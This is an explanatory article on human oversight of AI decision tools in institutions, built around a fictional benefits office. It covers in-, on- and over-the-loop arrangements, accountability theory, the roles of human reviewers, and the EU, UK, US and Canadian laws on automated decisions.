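# Human-in-the-loop oversight and accountability for AI systems in institutions

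## What human-in-the-loop oversight is and what it is for

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does, check its results, and can step in or overrule it. Institutions use it where AI affects someone's money, health, job or liberty, such as when a bank scores loan applicants, a hospital reads scans with software, or a public agency screens claims for fraud. The best-known form is the *human in the loop*, an arrangement in which a person must approve or decide each case before the AI output takes effect. People who ask for one usually hope that the person will catch the system's mistakes and that somebody will answer for the outcome, but an arrangement can achieve either without the other.

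*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. These different origins still cause confusion. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that computer scientists use the phrase both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. The annotator helps improve a future model, but the kind of involvement at issue in institutions is the manager's, which can change what happens to an applicant.

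The running example is a fictional benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month and uses an AI tool to recommend "pay" or "refuse" on each. The software company that built the tool and sold it to the office is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The office is the *deployer*, the institution that uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act. The caseworkers who check individual recommendations and can change them are *reviewers*. A reviewer's decision to depart from a recommendation is an *override*.

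### In, on and over the loop

With a human in the loop, a system that handles claims cannot issue a payment or refusal until a caseworker approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the person is out sick, claims pile up under the first arrangement, but under the second, payments and refusals keep going out with nobody there to stop a bad one. Baum and Laux draw the same distinction. At level 5 of an influential older scale of automation, the computer acts "if the human approves", while at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the two levels are adjacent, moving from 5 to 6 means that the action goes ahead, rather than being stopped, when the human doesn't respond.

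Under their definition, a mandatory signature puts a person in the loop however little thought goes into it, so having a human in the loop does not rule out *rubber-stamping*, the approval of outputs without examining them. Some institutions therefore add a standard for the review itself. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), human review is complete only when a responsible individual confirms that the output is factually correct, appropriate for its use, and something they will stand behind.

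*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example of a human on the loop in clinical trials. Software processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own. Staff monitor the software and take over the reports it flags, for instance when it is unclear whether a side effect was minor.

A *human over the loop* sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its results in aggregate, without handling individual cases. A hospital described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has a radiology governance committee that can restrict an AI tool to certain patient groups. It also has a radiologist who overrides the tool's reading of one patient's scan, and a clinical safety officer who looks for patterns in the false alarms and missed findings. Most sizable institutions will need a similar combination, because no single role can see both individual cases and overall trends.

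"Over the loop" is the least precise of these terms. Baum and Laux would count periodic review and setting limits in advance as forms of "on the loop". *Principles into Practice*, on military AI, uses "over" for an operator with strategic oversight who may have less ability to intervene or less information to act on. The Australian Government's glossary, *Key terms*, has entries for "in", "on" and "out of the loop", but not "over". Anyone who finds one of these phrases in a contract or policy should check what the human overseer can actually do.

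### Who can answer for an AI system

*Accountability* is a relation in which someone must explain and justify conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. The definition comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) calls the party that explains the *actor* and the party that judges the *forum*. When a claimant appeals against a refusal, for example, the benefits office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The office must explain how it reached the refusal, and the tribunal can question it on the weak points and overturn the decision. The same office also answers to auditors, to an ombudsman and, through a minister, to parliament, and each asks about different things.

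Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failure still counts if parliament can then act on it. But without any prospect of consequences, the actor is only providing information. A benefits office that publishes its tool's error rate has been transparent but is not yet accountable to anyone, because nobody in particular has the standing to question the figure and pass judgement on it.

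The tool itself is hard to treat as the actor, because it has no obligation to the tribunal and faces no consequences. It has no salary, licence, budget or career to lose, and if the office switches it off, the loss falls on the office. It does fit other parts of Bovens's account. Bovens allows an actor to be an individual or an organisation, so it need not be a human being, and a modern AI system can give fluent reasons for a refusal, and more when questioned, which looks much like explaining and justifying. *Algorithms and accountability*, part of an online ethics course at ethics-of-ai.mooc.fi, describes an algorithm as one of the causes of a wrong decision and distinguishes mere causes from morally responsible actions.

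Waltermann, a scholar at Maastricht University, disputes this. She calls it a misconception that artificial agents cannot be legally responsible because they are not "real agents", and she rejects the worry that legal responsibility for AI would give people something to hide behind. She has a case on the narrow legal point, since the law already treats companies as persons and could in principle do something similar for software. But a company has assets to seize and directors to replace. When an office deploys a tool that has neither, the accountable actor has to be a person or an organisation. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi give an example in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, where a bank uses AI to grant loans. The bank is the accountable party, and the customer is the forum, who can demand an explanation of the creditworthiness evaluation and perhaps get it revised.

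If the tool itself can't be held accountable, the institution still has to determine which people should be. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can hardly tell who did what. AI adds more people, including some at the provider, and Novelli and colleagues argue that its opaque and unpredictable outputs make responsibility even harder to trace. Putting a human in the loop can look like a solution because it links every decision to a named person. Whether that person is the right one to hold accountable depends on what the institution put them there to do.

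### The nine roles

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe that policymakers rarely state what they want the human to do, and suggest nine possible roles. The list is illustrative, and one person often fills several roles at once. Their paper uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, which includes some people on the loop.

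| Role | What the person is there for | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors and bias, and fit the result to unusual cases | A caseworker pays a claim that the tool wrongly marked "refuse" |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it breaks | Staff process claims by hand during a failure |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | A caseworker explains a refusal to the claimant |
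| Dignitary | To treat the affected person as a person | A caseworker hears the claimant before refusing |
| Accountability | To answer for the outcome, or take the blame | A caseworker signs the decision |
| Stand-in | To show that the institution took some precaution | The office mentions its caseworkers when a journalist calls |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Refusals wait for a person, so a fault cannot hit thousands of households overnight |
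| Warm body | To keep a human job | An agreement with the union protects caseworkers' posts |
| Interface | To link people with the system | A clerk enters the claimant's details and explains the result |

Most people think of the human's role as correcting errors. Michigan offers a real case similar to the benefits office example. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread. When people didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were still wrong, which shows that involving a person does not ensure that accusations are correct. The two groups of cases may have differed in other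 ways, so the difference in error rates doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers added.

One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a caseworker might refuse a claim because the tool recommends it, even though a payslip in the file shows that the claimant's income is under the limit. Experiments can measure how often reviewers do this, but the tendency means that institutions can't take it for granted that reviewers will correct the tool's errors.

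Another role for the human is to give reasons. People may accept a decision more readily, or contest it more effectively, if someone can tell them why it went against them. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, in a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, but the source of the data mattered far more to them than whether a human or a machine decided. If the caseworker cannot see why the tool recommended refusal, her explanation is made up afterwards, though it may still satisfy the claimant.

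The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a machine's decision about something important in a person's life reduces that person to a data profile, and having a human decide is itself a mark of respect. In the weak version, the human matters because of what she does for the claimant, such as listening or taking account of circumstances the form doesn't cover. The weak version is easier to defend, because it is hard to see how a human caseworker who approves a refusal without opening the file shows the claimant any respect.

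Accountability can be unfair to the person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may fairly answer for a decision if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. If she lacked them, she is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who is there to absorb blame. Elish's related term "moral crumple zone" describes a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. US safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. That is too little time for any driver to do anything useful, but it means a human was formally in control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against scapegoating reviewers for failures that are often outside their control.

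The stand-in role requires even less of the person, who only has to be there. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this role. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that "mere presence" does not amount to meaningful human involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

### When one role defeats another

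Suppose the benefits tool is right more often than the caseworker who checks it. When they disagree about a claim, one of them must be right, and over many claims it will more often be the tool. If she overrides it every time she disagrees, she makes the office's decisions worse. She can improve them only if she can identify the cases where her judgement is better than the tool's. Even if she can't, she can still explain to a claimant which rule the claim fell under and hear what he has to say. She can also answer for the decision before a tribunal, provided it was really hers to make. An office that cared only about accuracy would take away her power to override the tool, but it could not then fairly hold her responsible for the decision.

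The roles also have different requirements. To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to change the result. To give honest reasons for it, she needs insight into how the tool reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues note, no power to change it. To absorb blame, she only needs to be present. They borrow the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell the public "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk works well enough as an interface but is useless as a safeguard, and she will probably get the complaints.

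Friction can help or harm people in a benefits office, since a delay before a refusal gives someone time to notice a mistake, but the same delay before a payment may leave a household without rent. Job protection raises a subtler problem because people tend to present it as error correction. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that only they will catch the machine's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues object that this argument hides the option of demanding a better algorithm. They don't claim that accuracy must always come first, and they think a human judge might be worth keeping in criminal sentencing even if software predicted reoffending better, which they consider very uncertain. They advise anyone who requires a human to state what the human is for, since otherwise nobody can equip the person for the job or tell whether they are doing it.

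### Human decisions across the life cycle

By the time a caseworker opens a claim, other people have settled most of what she can do about it. Crootof and colleagues complain that a narrow focus on the individual decision hides these people, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop across the whole life of a system for a similar reason. In the benefits office, the *life cycle* starts with purpose, when senior officials decide what problem the tool should solve and whether solving it requires AI. At the stage of design or purchase, the provider's engineers choose the training data, and the office's buyers choose the product and negotiate the contract. In testing, someone decides how many wrong refusals are acceptable. At deployment, managers decide which claims go through the tool and whether a caseworker must approve each result. During operation, the caseworker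 decides whether to follow a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate a run of odd refusals. When something changes, such as the benefit rules or the provider's software, someone has to decide whether the old test results still hold. At retirement, officials decide when to switch the tool off, who will handle open claims, and how long to keep the records that a claimant may need for an appeal.

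## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Laws treat human reviewers like the caseworker in the benefits office in two ways. Some restrict decisions made without real human involvement, so her review matters mainly because it takes a refusal outside the restriction. Others regulate the AI system whether or not anyone reviews its output, and require that someone can understand, overrule and stop it. The European Union has one law of each kind. Its restriction on automated decisions has applied since 2018 and recently led to one of the largest data protection fines ever. Its rules on overseeing AI systems mostly start in December 2027.

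### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. If the benefits tool sent out refusals by itself, Article 22 would apply to each one.

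An institution may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards. The benefits office would probably need such a law, since it has no contract with claimants, and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as the medical records in a disability claim.

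The EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition rather than a right that people must invoke. On that reading, an office that automates refusals without a valid exception breaks the law even if no claimant objects.

Much then depends on the word "solely". In joint guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018, the authorities said that a token review does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. If a caseworker routinely applies the tool's recommendations without any real influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no expected number of overrides, so regulators must judge each arrangement on the evidence. This can be hard, because a very low override rate may mean that the caseworkers are lazy or that the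 tool is very good.

The Court of Justice of the EU widened Article 22 in December 2023 with its *SCHUFA* ruling (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could but would have no duty to under Article 22.

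The ruling makes it risky for the benefits office to assume that having a caseworker make the final decision is enough to satisfy the law. A claimant could argue that caseworkers draw so strongly on the tool's recommendation that the recommendation is the real decision. It is unclear how far this argument would extend. In *SCHUFA*, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. That seems different from a caseworker who reads each file and agrees with the tool 95% of the time because it is right about that often, though the rates of agreement might be similar.

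In February 2025 the Court also clarified that an institution must explain to people the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision (C-203/22). If the institution believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim before the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. An office that buys its tool therefore needs enough information from the provider to give such an explanation.

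### The Uber fine

The largest fine so far for breaking Article 22 followed complaints from 171 French Uber drivers. A human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted the complaints in 2020 to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It fined the company EUR 824,990,000 in August 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

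Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. When it flagged possible fraud, such as an unnecessary detour to inflate a fare, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, or to permanent deactivation if they persisted. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while deactivated. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in making them. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which breached Article 13 of the GDPR.

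Uber disputes much of this. As Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet.

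The authority based the fine on the company's size. Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about EUR 44.5 billion, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The legal maximum is 4% of turnover, or roughly EUR 1.78 billion, so the EUR 825 million fine was a little under half the maximum.

The case offers limited guidance to institutions that already have reviewers. The authority found no human involvement at all, so it didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. The appeal could raise that question if Uber shows that people reviewed the permanent deactivations. The case is more informative about when review should happen. Uber pointed to drivers' opportunity to dispute a suspension, but a driver who wins a dispute after a week has still lost a week's income. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human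 should have looked at the decisions first.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

The European Commission had proposed amending Article 22, but the EU had not done so as of late October 2026. The proposal would let institutions rely on the contract exception even where a person could make the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

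The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those negotiations produce a new law, institutions have to follow the existing text.

### The five abilities in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, which include many that affect people's jobs, credit, education or public benefits. The benefits tool would count as high-risk because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

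Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

1. **Understand and monitor the system.** Overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. If the benefits tool handles irregular income badly, the caseworker needs to know that before she gets a claim from a freelance musician.
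2. **Stay aware of automation bias.** This applies especially to systems that make recommendations for a person to decide on, as the benefits tool does.
3. **Interpret the output.** A score of 0.8 beside "refuse" might be an estimated probability that the claimant is ineligible, or it might only show that the claim ranks above 80% of others. A caseworker who confuses the two will misjudge how much weight to give it.
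4. **Disregard or override the output.** Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. An office might need the power to reverse an output when a mistake comes to light only after the refusal has gone out.
5. **Stop the system.** They must be able to intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. For a benefits tool, a safe state would presumably mean that open claims go to staff, and certainly not that the office refuses them by default.

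The list does not require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop might satisfy Article 14, if that level of oversight suits the risks. In the EU, the pressure to put a person in the loop for individual decisions comes mostly from Article 22 of the GDPR.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is the exception. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. However, this rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, settings in which a false match can lead to an arrest.

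Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the five abilities. A caseworker can read the provider's warnings on the screen and in the manual and still approve a wrong refusal at the end of a long day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers, arguing that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits office, for example, the provider doesn't decide how many claims each caseworker must finish in a day. The article also examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce.

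### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 deals with some of what the provider can't control. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The office therefore can't give the job to a junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to change anything. The Act doesn't explain what "support" includes. It would be odd to read it as excluding time, since a caseworker with thirty seconds per claim can do little with her training or authority. But Article 26 sets no limit on workload and leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.

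The European Commission's *Article 26* also gives the institution duties beyond the individual case. The institution must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial services law.

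Some of the duties are about openness. The office must tell claimants when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. A public authority may not use an unregistered system if the Act requires it to be in the EU's database of high-risk systems.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do this assessment. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how the deployer will carry out human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people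 can complain. The deployer then notifies the authority of the results. A regulator could later compare the oversight described in the assessment with what caseworkers actually do.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office may face a penalty in one country but not in another.

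### When the AI Act's rules start

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal text sets two starting dates for the high-risk rules, including Articles 14, 26 and 27. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

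If a system is already on the market or in use when the rules take effect, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer with an older recruitment tool therefore has no fixed date by which it must comply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A benefits office that installs its tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

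Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures on their staff's AI literacy. Originally, those measures had to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of literacy. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires only measures that support its development, and expressly does not require a guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The July changes did not alter the text of Articles 14 and 26, so the stronger duty to choose competent and trained overseers remains, but it does not apply until the later dates.

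### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

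The larger change is that the new articles generally permit significant decisions without such involvement if safeguards are in place, whereas the old article allowed them only under its three exceptions. The institution must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A British benefits office might therefore automate refusals based on income alone, while a disability claim that depends on medical evidence would usually still need a person or a specific legal ground for automation. For the income claims, a human may get involved only if the claimant objects to a refusal.

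The test of meaningful involvement therefore decides which claimants get these safeguards. Government ministers can make regulations that specify when involvement counts as meaningful and when it doesn't. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on the new test, and institutions should check the current version. The ICO's earlier guidance on AI, written for the old Article 22, required reviewers to weigh up and interpret the tool's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A caseworker who sees only the tool's summary, and not the payslips behind it, would struggle to meet these conditions.

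Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly concluded in September 2026 that a person's "mere presence" is not meaningful involvement. The committee can press the government to act, but its reports do not bind courts or regulators. Under the current Act, institutions still have to decide for themselves what counts as involvement rather than mere presence.

British public bodies also have a much older duty that does not depend on data protection law. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against an education minister who had tried to stop Tameside council from changing its plans for local schools. Under what is now called the *Tameside* principle, a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that this duty of inquiry covers officials who rely on AI advice.

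If he is right, a caseworker can't adopt a recommendation merely because the office bought the tool from a reputable company. She, or the office on her behalf, would have to make reasonable inquiries into what the tool considered and whether it suits this kind of claim. The argument is attractive because it applies even when a human is involved enough that Articles 22A to 22D don't cover the decision. But courts usually let the public body decide how much inquiry is needed, and intervene only when its choice was unreasonable. The duty also doesn't help someone turned down by a private bank, and a claimant can enforce it only by going to court.

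### The United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the rules depend on who is making the decision. For federal agencies, the main document is memo M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It treats AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't by itself exempt it from the memo.

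Before deploying high-impact AI, agencies must test it and complete an impact assessment. They must also monitor it after deployment, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and accountability. Where appropriate, they must give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver. The memo is less specific than Article 14 about what an overseer must be able to do. Because it is an instruction to agencies, a person refused a federal benefit generally could not sue to enforce it.

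Under its consumer privacy law, California regulates how private businesses use "automated decisionmaking technology". The state finished the rules in September 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo's explainer on automated decisions. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must give notice before using the technology and explain on request how they used it. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

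California's rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they define the human involvement needed to avoid this more precisely than the GDPR does. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who can reject the software's ranking but doesn't know what it measures would fail the first condition. If she meets all three, the applicant has none of the notice, opt-out or access rights that the rules create.

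A narrower California law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), covers health insurance. Since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer whose doctor signs denials without reading them therefore appears to break the law, even though a human made every decision. The Act does not stop software from approving care, which seems sensible because the patient has much more to lose from a wrong denial than from a quick approval.

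Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it in 2025. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects on people are more serious or harder to undo, a human must make the final decision.

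The directive covers systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid it by having an official click "approve". The department still has duties such as giving notice, explaining decisions and telling people how to challenge them. The weak point is the requirement that a human make the final decision at the higher levels, because an official who always adopts the recommendation could leave much the same records as one who thinks about every file.

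### How adding a human can remove safeguards

The table compares what these laws require of the human reviewer. The last column shows whether each law's main protections still apply once a person is genuinely involved in the decision.

| Law | What the human must know | What the human must do | What the human must be able to change | Still applies with real human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
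| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Enough to judge the case competently | Consider the relevant data | The decision | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU, from December 2027) | The system's capacities and limits, how to read its output, and the risk of automation bias | Monitor the system, and have two people verify biometric matches | Any output, and whether the system keeps running | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified in the articles | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or intervene when the person asks | Not specified, though the ICO's earlier guidance expects authority to reject the recommendation | No |
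| Memo M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | Whatever their training for the role covers | Provide suitable oversight, and hear appeals where appropriate | Not specified in detail | Yes |
| California's automated decision rules (from January 2027) | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | The decision | No |
| SB 1120 (California health insurance) | The clinical issues in the case | Consider the patient's history, circumstances and the provider's recommendation | The finding on medical necessity, which is theirs to make | Yes |
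| Canada's directive | How the system works, through training | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | The final decision at those levels | Yes |

Under the three laws with "No" in the last column, a person who gets a human decision may have fewer rights than someone who gets an automated one. Suppose two companies in the EU use the same software to screen job applicants. The first lets the software reject people by itself, which Article 22 allows only under certain exceptions. If the company relies on the exception for a contract or for consent, rejected applicants can demand that a human review the decision. At the second company, a qualified recruiter examines every proposed rejection and has the power to change it. If she misses the software's mistake, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to a second review or to contest the result. The GDPR's general rules, such as those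 on accurate data and access to it, still protect applicants at both companies.

Legislators draw the line there because officials and managers use software in a great many decisions, and a law that covered all of them would be expensive to follow. Requiring meaningful involvement also stops institutions from avoiding the law by simply having someone sign off on the software's decisions. It gives them a reason to train reviewers properly, since a token review could lead to a fine like Uber's.

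These tests assess the reviewer's authority, knowledge and effort, but not how many errors she catches. Under the law, her review in effect replaces the applicant's right to challenge the decision, which is fair if she reliably catches the software's mistakes. In Michigan, 44% of fraud allegations were wrong even where a human had taken part. Some of those reviewers might have failed a test of meaningful involvement, but an attentive and authorised reviewer can also be wrong, and then the applicant has lost a safeguard.

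The institution is also the first to judge whether its own review is meaningful. A rejected applicant usually can't see how long the recruiter spent on the file, and so may not know there is anything to complain about. Regulators can find out, but slowly. The French drivers' complaint reached the CNIL in 2020, and the fine came six years later.

Laws that regulate the system, or the type of decision, largely avoid this problem. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, institutions using a covered system will have to tell people that it helped decide their case, even if a human made the final choice. Article 86 also entitles people significantly affected by many such decisions to an explanation of the system's role. But it does not entitle them to a new human decision, so the second company's applicant could learn how the software contributed to the rejection and still have no right under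 the Act to have it reconsidered.

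## Assigning responsibility inside the institution

The AI Act will require the benefits office to give oversight to competent people with real authority, but the office must decide who they are and who supervises them. In UK financial regulation, the senior managers regime leaves a similar gap. It makes named individuals answer for defined areas of a firm's business, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that it prescribes no such responsibility for AI, so firms have to assign it themselves. An institution that puts this off will be arguing about who was responsible after something has gone wrong, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

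### The people who need a role

An institution with a tool like the benefits office's has eight roles to fill. A small institution will have to give some people two roles, which is fine as long as nobody checks their own work.

The *governing board* decides what the institution will not use AI for and how much risk of wrong decisions it will accept. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial authorities, suggests that a board could prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas. The board needs regular reports on failures and audit findings to know whether the institution is staying within its limits. A benefits board that sees only the number of claims processed per day will think all is well even when claims are being wrongly decided.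 The board answers to the minister, or in a company to shareholders and regulators.

The *accountable executive* is the senior manager who decides whether the tool goes live and whether it stays in use. She needs the full test results, unedited by the project team, and she answers to the board. She doesn't have to check claims herself. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* explains that the UK regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally, but they must be able to show they took reasonable steps. For instance, if appeals against refusals doubled in March, she should be able to show what she asked and what she did about it.

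The *system owner* is the named manager who answers for one AI system throughout its use. In the benefits office, this should be the head of claims rather than the head of IT, because the head of claims decides which cases go through the tool and how many each caseworker must finish. The system owner also decides when to pause the tool, reports to the executive, and needs to see overrides, complaints, successful appeals and any warnings from the provider. When the owner changes jobs, a named successor must take over the same day.

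The *reviewer* decides individual claims. She needs to see the claimant's file as well as the tool's recommendation, and to know where the tool tends to go wrong. She answers to the system owner, usually through a supervisor, for her own judgement on the cases she sees.

The *independent validator* tests whether the tool works on the office's own claims and decides whether the evidence supports using it. He must not have built, chosen or bought the tool. He needs access to it, a good sample of past claims and the provider's test data, and he should answer to someone with no stake in the launch date, such as a head of risk. A provider's reputation can't replace this work. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary algorithm that numerous hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed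 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all admissions.

The *compliance officer* or *data protection officer* advises on whether the planned use is lawful. Public authorities in the EU must have a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. The officer needs to know what data the tool uses and how much the caseworkers actually influence the result, since much of the law depends on that. The officer does not decide whether to launch the tool, because they would later have to monitor their own decision.

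The *internal auditor* chooses what to examine and reports on whether everyone else is doing their job. The auditor answers to the board, usually through its audit committee. The auditor also needs access to records and staff without asking the system owner first.

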